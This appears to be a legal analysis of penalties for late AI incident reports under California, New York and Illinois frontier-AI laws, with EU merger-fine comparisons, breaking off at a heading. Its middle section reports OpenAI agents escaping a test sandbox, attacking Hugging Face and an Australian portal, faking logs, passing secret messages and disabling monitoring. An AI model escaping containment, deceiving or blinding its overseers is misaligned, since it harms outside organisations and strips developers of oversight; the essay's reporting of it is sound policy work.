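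Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it applied strict standards to expensive models even when companies used them for basic tasks. He added in his veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, originally set penalties of up to $10 million, tiered by type of violation, and required independent audits from 2030. Amendments in the bill's last weeks cut the maximum to $1 million and dropped the tiers and the audits. The committee called the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047.

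The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still thought $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error." They wanted more time for investigations, because a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. They also wanted a right to cure of at least 60 days. A right to cure lets a company avoid a penalty by fixing a violation, usually after the state has pointed it out. The legislature did not add one, which would have made the deadline for incident reports close to meaningless, since a developer could have waited until the state noticed a missing report and then filed it without penalty.

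### Attempts to change the law in 2026

The first prominent test of SB 53's reporting duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The 2025 amendments had narrowed several categories of incident in this way, to cases of actual harm. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original bill.

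On 21 August OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the act, which it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted the act to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

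If such conduct also became reportable, developers would have more reporting deadlines to meet, but the maximum penalty for missing one would still be $1 million, because the request, as The Next Web described it, didn't include a change to the cap. The request came in the last days of the legislative session and doesn't seem to have succeeded, since Newsom was still recommending expanded incident reporting in November.

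Newsom's recommendations, released on 18 November, went well beyond reporting to include independent safety testing throughout a model's development and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January 2027, promised to move quickly on legislation. Newsom planned an executive order that would let state agencies put new AI rules into effect faster (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

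The most detailed proposal so far is Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, announced in December. It would require the leading developers to publish monthly reports on their most advanced models. The reports would include how developers divide computing power between safety work and improving capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify them. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also limit how much computing power companies can spend on self-improving AI, with Cal OES adjusting the limit every quarter. Cal OES would then set rules for developers as well as receive their reports.

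Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office sued OpenAI in November over the July incident, is sponsoring the bill and says he is monitoring compliance with SB 53. Becker's monthly reports would make part of that work easier because anyone could notice if a developer failed to publish one, whereas SB 53's incident reports and summaries are confidential.

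## New York and Illinois: later laws on the California model

New York's penalty clause is almost identical to California's. It covers the same four failures, applies only to large frontier developers, and lets the Attorney General sue for up to $1 million for a first violation. However, the cap rises to $3 million for each "subsequent" violation, according to the New York State Senate's copy of the clause. The $1 million figure is a maximum, and a court could award far less, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes fines "starting at $1 million" in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The clause applies from 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect.

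### What counts as a subsequent violation

In New York, a developer that has been late once faces a maximum penalty three times as high the next time, whereas California's maximum is the same for every late incident report.

The act doesn't define "subsequent", and how a court reads the word could more than double the maximum penalty. Suppose a developer fails to report five incidents in 2027, and the Attorney General sues over all five at once. If a subsequent violation is any violation after the first, the combined cap is $1 million plus four times $3 million, or $13 million. If the higher cap applies only after a court has found an earlier violation, all five count as first violations and the combined cap is $5 million.

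The Attorney General could argue that the word ordinarily means "later". New York's legislature has also written the narrower rule into its Penal Law, which treats someone as a repeat felon only if they were sentenced for the first crime before committing the second. The RAISE Act has no such condition. Tarn could answer that the higher cap exists to punish companies that ignored a first penalty, and that courts usually read penalty clauses narrowly.

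The clause also leaves unclear whether a settlement without an admission counts as a first violation. Tarn would want to settle without admitting a violation, and the Attorney General would want a written admission. Tarn might even fight a small first penalty in court, because losing would triple the penalty cap for every later violation. The two violations don't have to be of the same kind, and the clause sets no time limit on how long the first one counts. Missing a deadline to publish a framework in 2027 could therefore raise the penalty cap for a late or missing incident report in 2035.

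One incident can also lead to several violations. Suppose Tarn commits in its framework to report incidents within 48 hours. It learns of one on 1 March, tells nobody, and announces in April that its models have never escaped its control, which it knows to be false. Tarn has failed to follow its framework, missed the 72-hour deadline and made a misleading statement. The combined cap would be $7 million if the second and third violations count as subsequent, compared with $3 million for three violations in California.

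The clause preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. That argument shouldn't excuse a late report, because the violation is the failure to report on time, whoever caused the incident.

New York's Attorney General probably has three years to sue, the state's general limit for a penalty created by statute, compared with one year in California. The Attorney General may also be able to get a court order requiring a developer that keeps missing deadlines to send its missing reports. New York's Executive Law lets the office ask a judge to stop a business's repeated illegal acts, and the RAISE Act leaves remedies under other laws in place, according to the text of the 2026 amendments (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

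But the RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that California's act has no such limit. If Tarn built a model in California and only its engineers there use it, Tarn doesn't have to report to New York when the model deceives them, but it probably does if engineers in a Manhattan office use the model too.

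### The charge of $1,000 a day

New York's daily penalty applies to the disclosure statement, in which a large developer gives its business names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The New York State Senate's text sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer operates without a current statement or leaves false information in it uncorrected. The daily penalty does not apply to late incident reports or late summaries of internal-use risk.

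The new office inside DFS is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It can impose this penalty itself, after giving the developer notice and a hearing. For any other late document, New York has to go to court.

The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, so it would take nearly three years to reach $1 million. But it comes on top of any other penalty. The Attorney General could argue that a disclosure statement is also a "document required to be published or transmitted" under the act, and sue for up to $1 million more. Tarn would reply that the legislature chose a smaller penalty for this document.

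A developer must renew its statement after any material change, and a private company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. A funding round that brings in a large new investor could therefore make the statement out of date without the developer noticing, and the act allows no grace period for filing a new one.

A missing disclosure statement is also much easier to discover than a missing incident report. DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so anyone can see if a well-known developer is absent.

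### How the DFS office differs from Cal OES

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In September, Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, who had run compliance at an AI security company. Large developers pay proportional shares of the office's direct and indirect costs.

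Unlike Cal OES, DIGIT can write rules to implement the act. It can also consider requiring more information from developers, including what happened after an incident. DIGIT could require each incident report to include the date when the developer learned of the incident, so that the report alone would show whether it met the 72-hour deadline. If a court accepted that this rule was part of the reporting section, a developer that refused to include the date would be failing to report "as required".

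DIGIT also has clearer instructions than Cal OES about sharing documents with the Attorney General. It must consider passing on both incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk, whereas Cal OES may share only incident reports. But DIGIT can decide not to share them, and the instruction covers only documents it has received, so it doesn't require DIGIT to tell anyone that a report is missing.

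New York keeps more control than California if federal reporting rules replace its own, because developers must still send DIGIT a copy of each federal incident report when they submit it, according to the New York State Senate's text of the reporting section. DIGIT could then compare the date of the incident with the date of the report.

DFS has long experience with late notices. Its cybersecurity regulation for banks, insurers and other financial companies also sets a 72-hour deadline. According to an article in the National Law Review, AI developers should expect similarly intense examinations, with detailed requests for documents. But DIGIT may have less power than this suggests. In 2021, a mortgage lender paid DFS $1.5 million after examiners found an unreported data breach. DFS could find the breach because it licensed the lender and could inspect its records. The RAISE Act doesn't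 require AI developers to be licensed, and it doesn't expressly let DIGIT inspect them or demand their files.

New York Attorney General Letitia James can investigate, and on 17 November she announced a unit to do so. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and will also enforce laws on chatbots and AI-generated intimate images, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division, will run it. James was still hiring staff six weeks before the act was due to take effect.

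The states could also compare the reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that they exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If Tarn had reported an incident to New York but not to California, both states could then see the discrepancy, although it might only mean that California's longer deadline hadn't passed.

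### From $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had penalties ten times as high, capped at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The penalties also applied to late incident reports. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the original text.

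Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains. She had negotiated the amendments with the bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

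Her objection is a reason to define the duties more clearly, but it doesn't explain why the penalties had to fall. Consistency with California is a stronger argument for the cut. Morrison Foerster's lawyers expected the amendments to make it easier for developers to comply in several states. But the size of the penalty hardly affects how easily developers can comply with incident reporting rules. A developer can use the same reporting process in both states whether the penalty for a late report is $1 million or $10 million. The deadlines still differ, because New York kept its 72-hour limit.

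New York cut its maximum penalties for both first and repeat violations by 90%. The cap for a first violation now matches California's $1 million, but the cap for repeat violations is higher. The argument for the original amounts is that the largest developers can easily afford $1 million. The legislature called timely incident reporting "essential" in the amending bill itself, which seems inconsistent with cutting the penalty for late reports so sharply.

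The amendments also took away the Attorney General's direct access to incident reports. Under the 2025 text, developers would have sent each report to her office, which could have checked whether it was late.

### Illinois adds audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. As in New York, the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can seek them. The act takes effect on the same day as New York's, but large developers don't need a framework until 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

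Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, which California and New York do not. Failing to obtain one is a violation, in addition to the failures that the other two states penalise. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the emergency management agency, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Because the 30 days start only when the report arrives, a developer could try to gain time by having its auditor finish later.

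An auditor might find an incident that a developer never reported, but whether the state would learn of it depends on what the auditor must examine and what the developer can redact. Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the emergency management agency raised concerns about the bill. Lawmakers responded by clarifying what the audit should include, who could carry it out and how to protect proprietary information, according to the Daily Herald.

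| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cap for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| How incident reports reach the Attorney General | Cal OES may share them | DIGIT must consider sharing them | Developers send them directly |
| Registration and fees for large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
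| Yearly independent audits | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

If Tarn recognises an incident on a Monday and reports it to all three states the following Monday, it meets California's deadline but misses those in New York and Illinois. It would risk combined penalties of up to $2 million if these were its first violations in those two states, or $6 million if it had already violated both states' acts. If it never reported the incident, the combined maximum across all three states would be $3 million for a first-time violator and $7 million for a repeat one. A violation in New York presumably wouldn't count as a first violation in Illinois, because each act penalises breaches of its own rules.

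### What federal pre-emption would do to a penalty case

President Trump wants the federal government to use its power to override state laws, called pre-emption, on AI. In December 2025 he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states whose laws conflict with that policy. A White House official told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility".

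The order doesn't stop a state from collecting a penalty, because a president's instructions to federal agencies don't bind state attorneys general or state courts. StateScoop is therefore wrong to describe it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. If James sued Tarn in May 2027 over an incident report due in February, Tarn couldn't use the order as a defence. It would have to argue that the RAISE Act conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law.

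Trump also instructed the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. If the agency adopted one and courts agreed that it had the power to, Tarn would have a better defence for reports due after the standard took effect. Whether the standard also helped Tarn with the February report would depend on whether it applied to earlier conduct.

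When ML Strategies, a consultancy, wrote about the RAISE Act soon after Hochul signed it, the Justice Department's task force had not publicly taken action against any state. Filing a federal lawsuit against New York wouldn't by itself halt the case against Tarn. The Justice Department would need an injunction barring James from enforcing the act. That would stop the case, but Tarn might still owe the penalty if a higher court later lifted the injunction.

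It is even less clear whether Tarn could safely stop reporting while an injunction was in force. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), a dispute over an Illinois takeover law, Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether a state could later punish conduct that an injunction had protected. The Court left the question open, so a cautious developer would keep reporting.

Tarn could also sue New York itself, but it would need to act early, because federal courts usually refuse to interfere once a state has begun a penalty case and leave the company to raise its objections in state court. That restriction generally doesn't apply to the federal government, so the Justice Department could still intervene after the state's case had begun.

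If a court struck down only part of the RAISE Act, the act's severability clause would keep the rest in force. For example, if a judge found that the ban on misleading statements violated free speech rights, the Attorney General could still seek penalties for late incident reports.

Congress could settle the matter with a statute. The Great American AI Act, which a coalition of state lawmakers opposed in June because it would pre-empt state AI laws, was still a discussion draft in mid-November, according to StateScoop. A draft has no effect on a pending case, and a final law's effect would depend on its wording. If Congress barred states from *regulating* frontier developers starting on a certain date, James could argue that Tarn's earlier violation still counted. A ban on *enforcing* state laws would probably stop her case, even though Tarn missed the deadline before the ban began.

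Congress considered the second kind of ban in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. New York has three years to sue over a penalty, so under a ten-year ban, late reports from the start of the moratorium would never lead to a penalty unless Congress or a court paused that limit. Tarn would almost certainly not get back a penalty it had already paid.

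## OpenAI's 2026 incidents and the California lawsuit

SB 53 was the only one of the three state acts in force in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.) California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta still sued the company in November, under consumer protection and nuisance laws decades older than SB 53.

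### From the first signs to the lawsuit

OpenAI detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In June and July, agents taking a test of their hacking skills exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet, and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

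Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without outside help. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks.

Other states reacted first. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues in other states accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. They told the company to preserve its records and to stop such tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They thought OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, among others.

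On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. OpenAI published its account on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, published an independent account at about the same time. However, OpenAI had let them examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they had agreed not to investigate whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

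Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta filed the complaint on 16 November.

### Why OpenAI may have had nothing to report

SB 53 requires an incident report only if the event falls into one of four categories of critical safety incident. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) reviewed the categories in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that the company arguably had no duty to report. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so the same conclusion should apply under their acts.

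One category covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, including copying or changing them, if it results in death or bodily injury. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company, so the weights were arguably exposed. That exposure would not have triggered a report, because nobody was hurt.

Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents' conduct fits this quite well, since the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But to qualify, the attack would have had to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

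SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Most people would expect this category to cover the break-in, because OpenAI's agents left the environment OpenAI had built to contain them and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test. Under this category, a developer would not have to report even repeated escapes and attacks on other companies if nobody was physically hurt.

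That leaves deception, the only category that doesn't require actual harm. It has three conditions:

- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
- The way it does so demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to solve the task, because public reports didn't cover whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs are good evidence of deception, though the state would still have to show that they helped the agents get past OpenAI's controls or monitoring.

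Sources disagree about whether the act's exception for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the act expressly excludes this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and I think the wording supports them, because the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. A better example of an excluded test is one that Anthropic ran in April, when a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system.

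The condition on catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the attack did little financial damage and injured nobody, so it was far from the mass harm the act describes. They also noted that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions.

The state could answer that the condition concerns what an incident demonstrates, regardless of the damage it did. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack for more than two days, and OpenAI has said it didn't notice. But the condition requires "increased" risk, and the act doesn't define a baseline. The increase looks large compared with what OpenAI believed about its models in the spring, but much smaller compared with what other developers' models were doing that summer.

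A court could rule either way. Snow's testimony doesn't bind a judge, and he gave it about two weeks before METR published its findings. But OpenAI could cite the testimony as evidence that its reading was reasonable, which would at least help keep a penalty low.

Even if the break-in was reportable, the deadline would be contested. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 21 July, it had to report it within 15 days, by 5 August. If a company discovers a deception incident only when it learns of the deception, the 15 days may have started weeks later, when someone found the faked logs. If the warning signs that Bonta describes were enough to count as discovery, the 15 days started earlier. A court would mainly need to establish what OpenAI knew and when, but the independent investigators had agreed not to examine that.

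Another incident may fit the deception category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If this happened during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations wouldn't apply, although the condition on catastrophic risk still would. OpenAI may have reported the incident to Cal OES, but the public can't check because such reports are confidential.

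### Whether the threshold is too high

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This defense has some merit, because an office that received a report about every stolen password at an AI company would have trouble finding the few reports that mattered.

But critics of the threshold ask for much less than that. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model thefts and losses of control even if no harm results. They argue that under the current rules, governments will mostly receive reports of disasters they would have heard about anyway.

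They also object that, under the deception category, no report is due until a developer has the very information that reports are meant to bring out. A developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has grown, until it has investigated. To limit the burden, they suggest that a developer could send a simple notice at first and give details after it has dealt with the incident, or when officials ask.

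I find the critics more convincing, partly because the required reports are so short. A broader duty would also make late reports easier to punish, since a judge could decide whether a developer had lost control of a model without deciding whether the risk of catastrophe had increased.

State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He may be right, but the bill required developers to report an incident within 72 hours only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could therefore have made much the same argument about risk.

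Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The reporting threshold is so high that a company may send no incident reports for years whether it obeys the law or ignores it.

### What California is suing over

Bonta filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, with claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. In *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, Lansing (2026) quotes Bonta as saying that OpenAI's technology may be new but California's laws against deceptive business practices and public harm are not.

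The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bonta's office had already said that it would apply the law to AI companies. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the law's language as intentionally broad.

Much of the case is about what OpenAI told the public. Bonta alleges that the company promised secure test environments and robust monitoring while using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. To show that these promises were misleading, he doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured, that a model deceived its developer or that OpenAI missed a deadline.

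Under the Unfair Competition Law, a practice is "unlawful" if it breaks another law, called the predicate. SB 53 could serve as a predicate, but the caption of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance. In the introduction, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and obstructing investigators, but doesn't mention any report that OpenAI owed to Cal OES. The accounts of the claims by Xinhua, Boone, and Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, don't mention SB 53 either. The state may still rely on SB 53, since a caption doesn't have to list every predicate, but the suit is not mainly about a late or missing notification.

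If Bonta wants to use SB 53, he would do better to argue that OpenAI failed to follow its own safety framework. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. That argument wouldn't depend on whether anyone was hurt, whereas an argument that OpenAI should have reported the Hugging Face attack would conflict with Snow's testimony.

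OpenAI has faced an accusation about its framework before. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that the company had violated SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it had complied and that the relevant wording in its framework was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53's penalty clause doesn't. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he describes, give up any profits from them and pay back money it obtained improperly. He has four years after a violation to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but probably only one year to seek a penalty under SB 53.

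Public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community or a large number of people. It carries no fixed penalty, but a court can order the defendant to remove the danger at its own expense. This can cost far more than a fine. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint. A judge would first have to accept that unsafe AI testing is a nuisance, and I don't know of an earlier case that decided this.

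### How a court would count violations

Bonta has asked for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation, which the law doesn't define.

California courts have counted violations differently for different kinds of conduct. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted misled customers rather than the lies each one heard. In a case over the online retailer Overstock's price comparisons, the trial court counted days. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, under this law and the state's false advertising law. The trial judge had set $1,250 per violation and counted individual brochures, sales conversations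 and other communications.

The table shows how much the unit could matter for OpenAI. The first three numbers come from the state's allegations, and the last is hypothetical.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| A single action by an attacking agent | 17,600 | $88 million |
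| A Californian who saw a misleading statement about safety | 1 million | $5 billion |

Counting violations per person is the most natural method for misleading statements, so the state has a strong reason to focus on what OpenAI told its users. A judge would be unlikely to impose anything close to $5 billion. The court must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, as well as the defendant's assets, and it can set the penalty per violation far below $2,500.

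For a late notification, this law would usually lead to a smaller penalty than SB 53. Tarn's report of 20 May was 65 days late. The maximum for a single defendant would be $162,500 if a court counted each day as a violation, or $2,500 if it counted one missed deadline. SB 53 would allow up to $1 million for the same delay.

### The alleged 80 losses of control

OpenAI allegedly told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

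Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the 30 September subpoena, according to Headwaters Wire. The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get the documents, because he can now demand them as evidence.

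OpenAI denies that it has been uncooperative. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. OpenAI also says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The statement didn't address the figure of 80.

Even if the figure is accurate, OpenAI may not have missed 80 deadlines. SB 53 requires a report of a loss of control only if someone is injured, and the introduction to the complaint describes no injuries. If all 80 had been reportable and OpenAI had reported none, the combined penalty cap would have been $80 million.

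No court has yet tested these allegations. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after being served, so OpenAI's formal answer was due in mid-December at the earliest. In his newsletter of 22 November, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

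### Long delays without a missed deadline

The clearest case of a late notice from OpenAI involves Australia. In June, OpenAI's agents broke into a government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but didn't access individual medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials heard about the breaches almost three months after they occurred. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and acknowledged it should have notified the government sooner, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

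OpenAI has therefore admitted that it was slow to tell a government about a serious incident, which is normally the hardest thing for an authority to prove. It still wouldn't owe a penalty under SB 53 unless the breach met the conditions of the deception category. A penalty case has to pass five steps, and this one probably fails at the first, which is whether the law required a report at all.

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their AI systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 didn't cover those cases either. Pusateri complained that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Other companies' conduct may make OpenAI's seem less unusual to a judge, though it is not a defence.

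It is not publicly known whether OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office before its 21 July announcement. KQED reported that a company spokesperson said at the time that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and "other government authorities", which KQED didn't name. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a blog post, which suggests that the AI Office had heard nothing beforehand.

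OpenAI's silence would be harder to defend in Europe than in California. It has signed the Code of Practice, whose five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach applies even if nobody is injured. OpenAI's first report was due by 26 July if it knew by 21 July that its models were involved, and if the Code applies to models that escape from a test, which lawyers doubt. In California, the same attack would have had no reporting deadline unless the faked logs and the agents' other behaviour met the deception test.

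## Fines for late notices under EU merger and data protection law

The Commission has not yet fined anyone under Article 101 of the AI Act, so the best evidence of how large fines are in practice under a turnover-based cap comes from older EU laws. Merger control and data protection law both require companies to notify an authority of certain events, and both cap the fine for a missed notice at a percentage of worldwide turnover. In the five cases compared below, the fines for late or incomplete notices were between 0.2 and 2.5 percent of the maximum allowed.

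### Notifying a merger before closing it

Companies planning a merger or takeover must notify the Commission if their turnover is large enough. Under Article 4(1) of the EU's Merger Regulation, the notice is due after they sign the agreement and before the buyer starts to take control. The article doesn't set a fixed number of days. Article 7(1) forbids the buyer to take control until the Commission has approved the deal. Competition lawyers call a breach of either rule "gun-jumping".

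The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its turnover for gun-jumping if the company acted intentionally or negligently. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as it must under the AI Act.

The fine for a missed merger notice used to be small. Before 2004, companies had one week after signing to notify a merger, and the fine for not doing so was between 1,000 and 50,000 ecus (the euro's predecessor). Advocate General Collins (2023) describes these rules in *Altice Group Lux v Commission*, an opinion advising the Court of Justice on how to decide the case. In 1998 the Commission fined Samsung 33,000 ecus for notifying a takeover late. The 2004 regulation raised the maximum fine for a missed notice to 10 percent of turnover, the cap that already applied to closing a deal early.

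### Altice: €52.9 million after two appeals

On 9 December 2014, the telecoms group Altice agreed to buy PT Portugal, a phone and internet company, for €7.4 billion. It notified the Commission on 25 February 2015, received approval on 20 April and announced on 2 June that it owned the shares.

Altice's purchase agreement gave it a veto over many of PT Portugal's decisions on senior staff, prices and contracts from the day of signing, according to the European Commission's *Case M.7993* (2018). Altice used this power several times before the Commission approved the deal. It also received confidential business data from PT Portugal, which was still its competitor. The Commission concluded that Altice had begun to take control when it signed, 78 days before it sent the notice.

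The Commission's first clue was a report in the newspaper Diário Económico, the day after Altice notified the deal, that Altice executives were already at PT Portugal. The Commission asked Altice about the visits in April 2015, and a year later it obtained the emails of 13 people at the two companies. It also found a warning in an internal Altice document that gun-jumping was "sometimes subject to very heavy fines".

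In April 2018 the Commission fined Altice €62.25 million for failing to notify in time and another €62.25 million for taking control early. On appeal, the General Court of the European Union cut the first fine by €6.22 million (*Le Tribunal rejette le recours d'Altice Europe contre la décision*, 2021). The court gave Altice credit for telling the Commission about the deal before signing and again soon afterwards (Slaughter and May, *Altice loses appeal against European Commission gun-jumping fine*).

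The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) then reduced the notification fine to €52,912,500, 15 percent below the original. The Commission had not explained why the two infringements deserved the same fine, even though it had found that the failure to notify happened at a single moment and the early takeover lasted more than four months. The Court left the fine for the early takeover unchanged.

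Altice had asked for a much larger reduction. It argued that about €450,000 was enough for the missed notice, which it calculated by dividing €62.25 million by the 137 days of the early takeover. Collins rejected this because an infringement that happens at a single moment has no duration to compare. The fine the Court set was more than 100 times what Altice had proposed.

### Canon: €14 million for a longer delay

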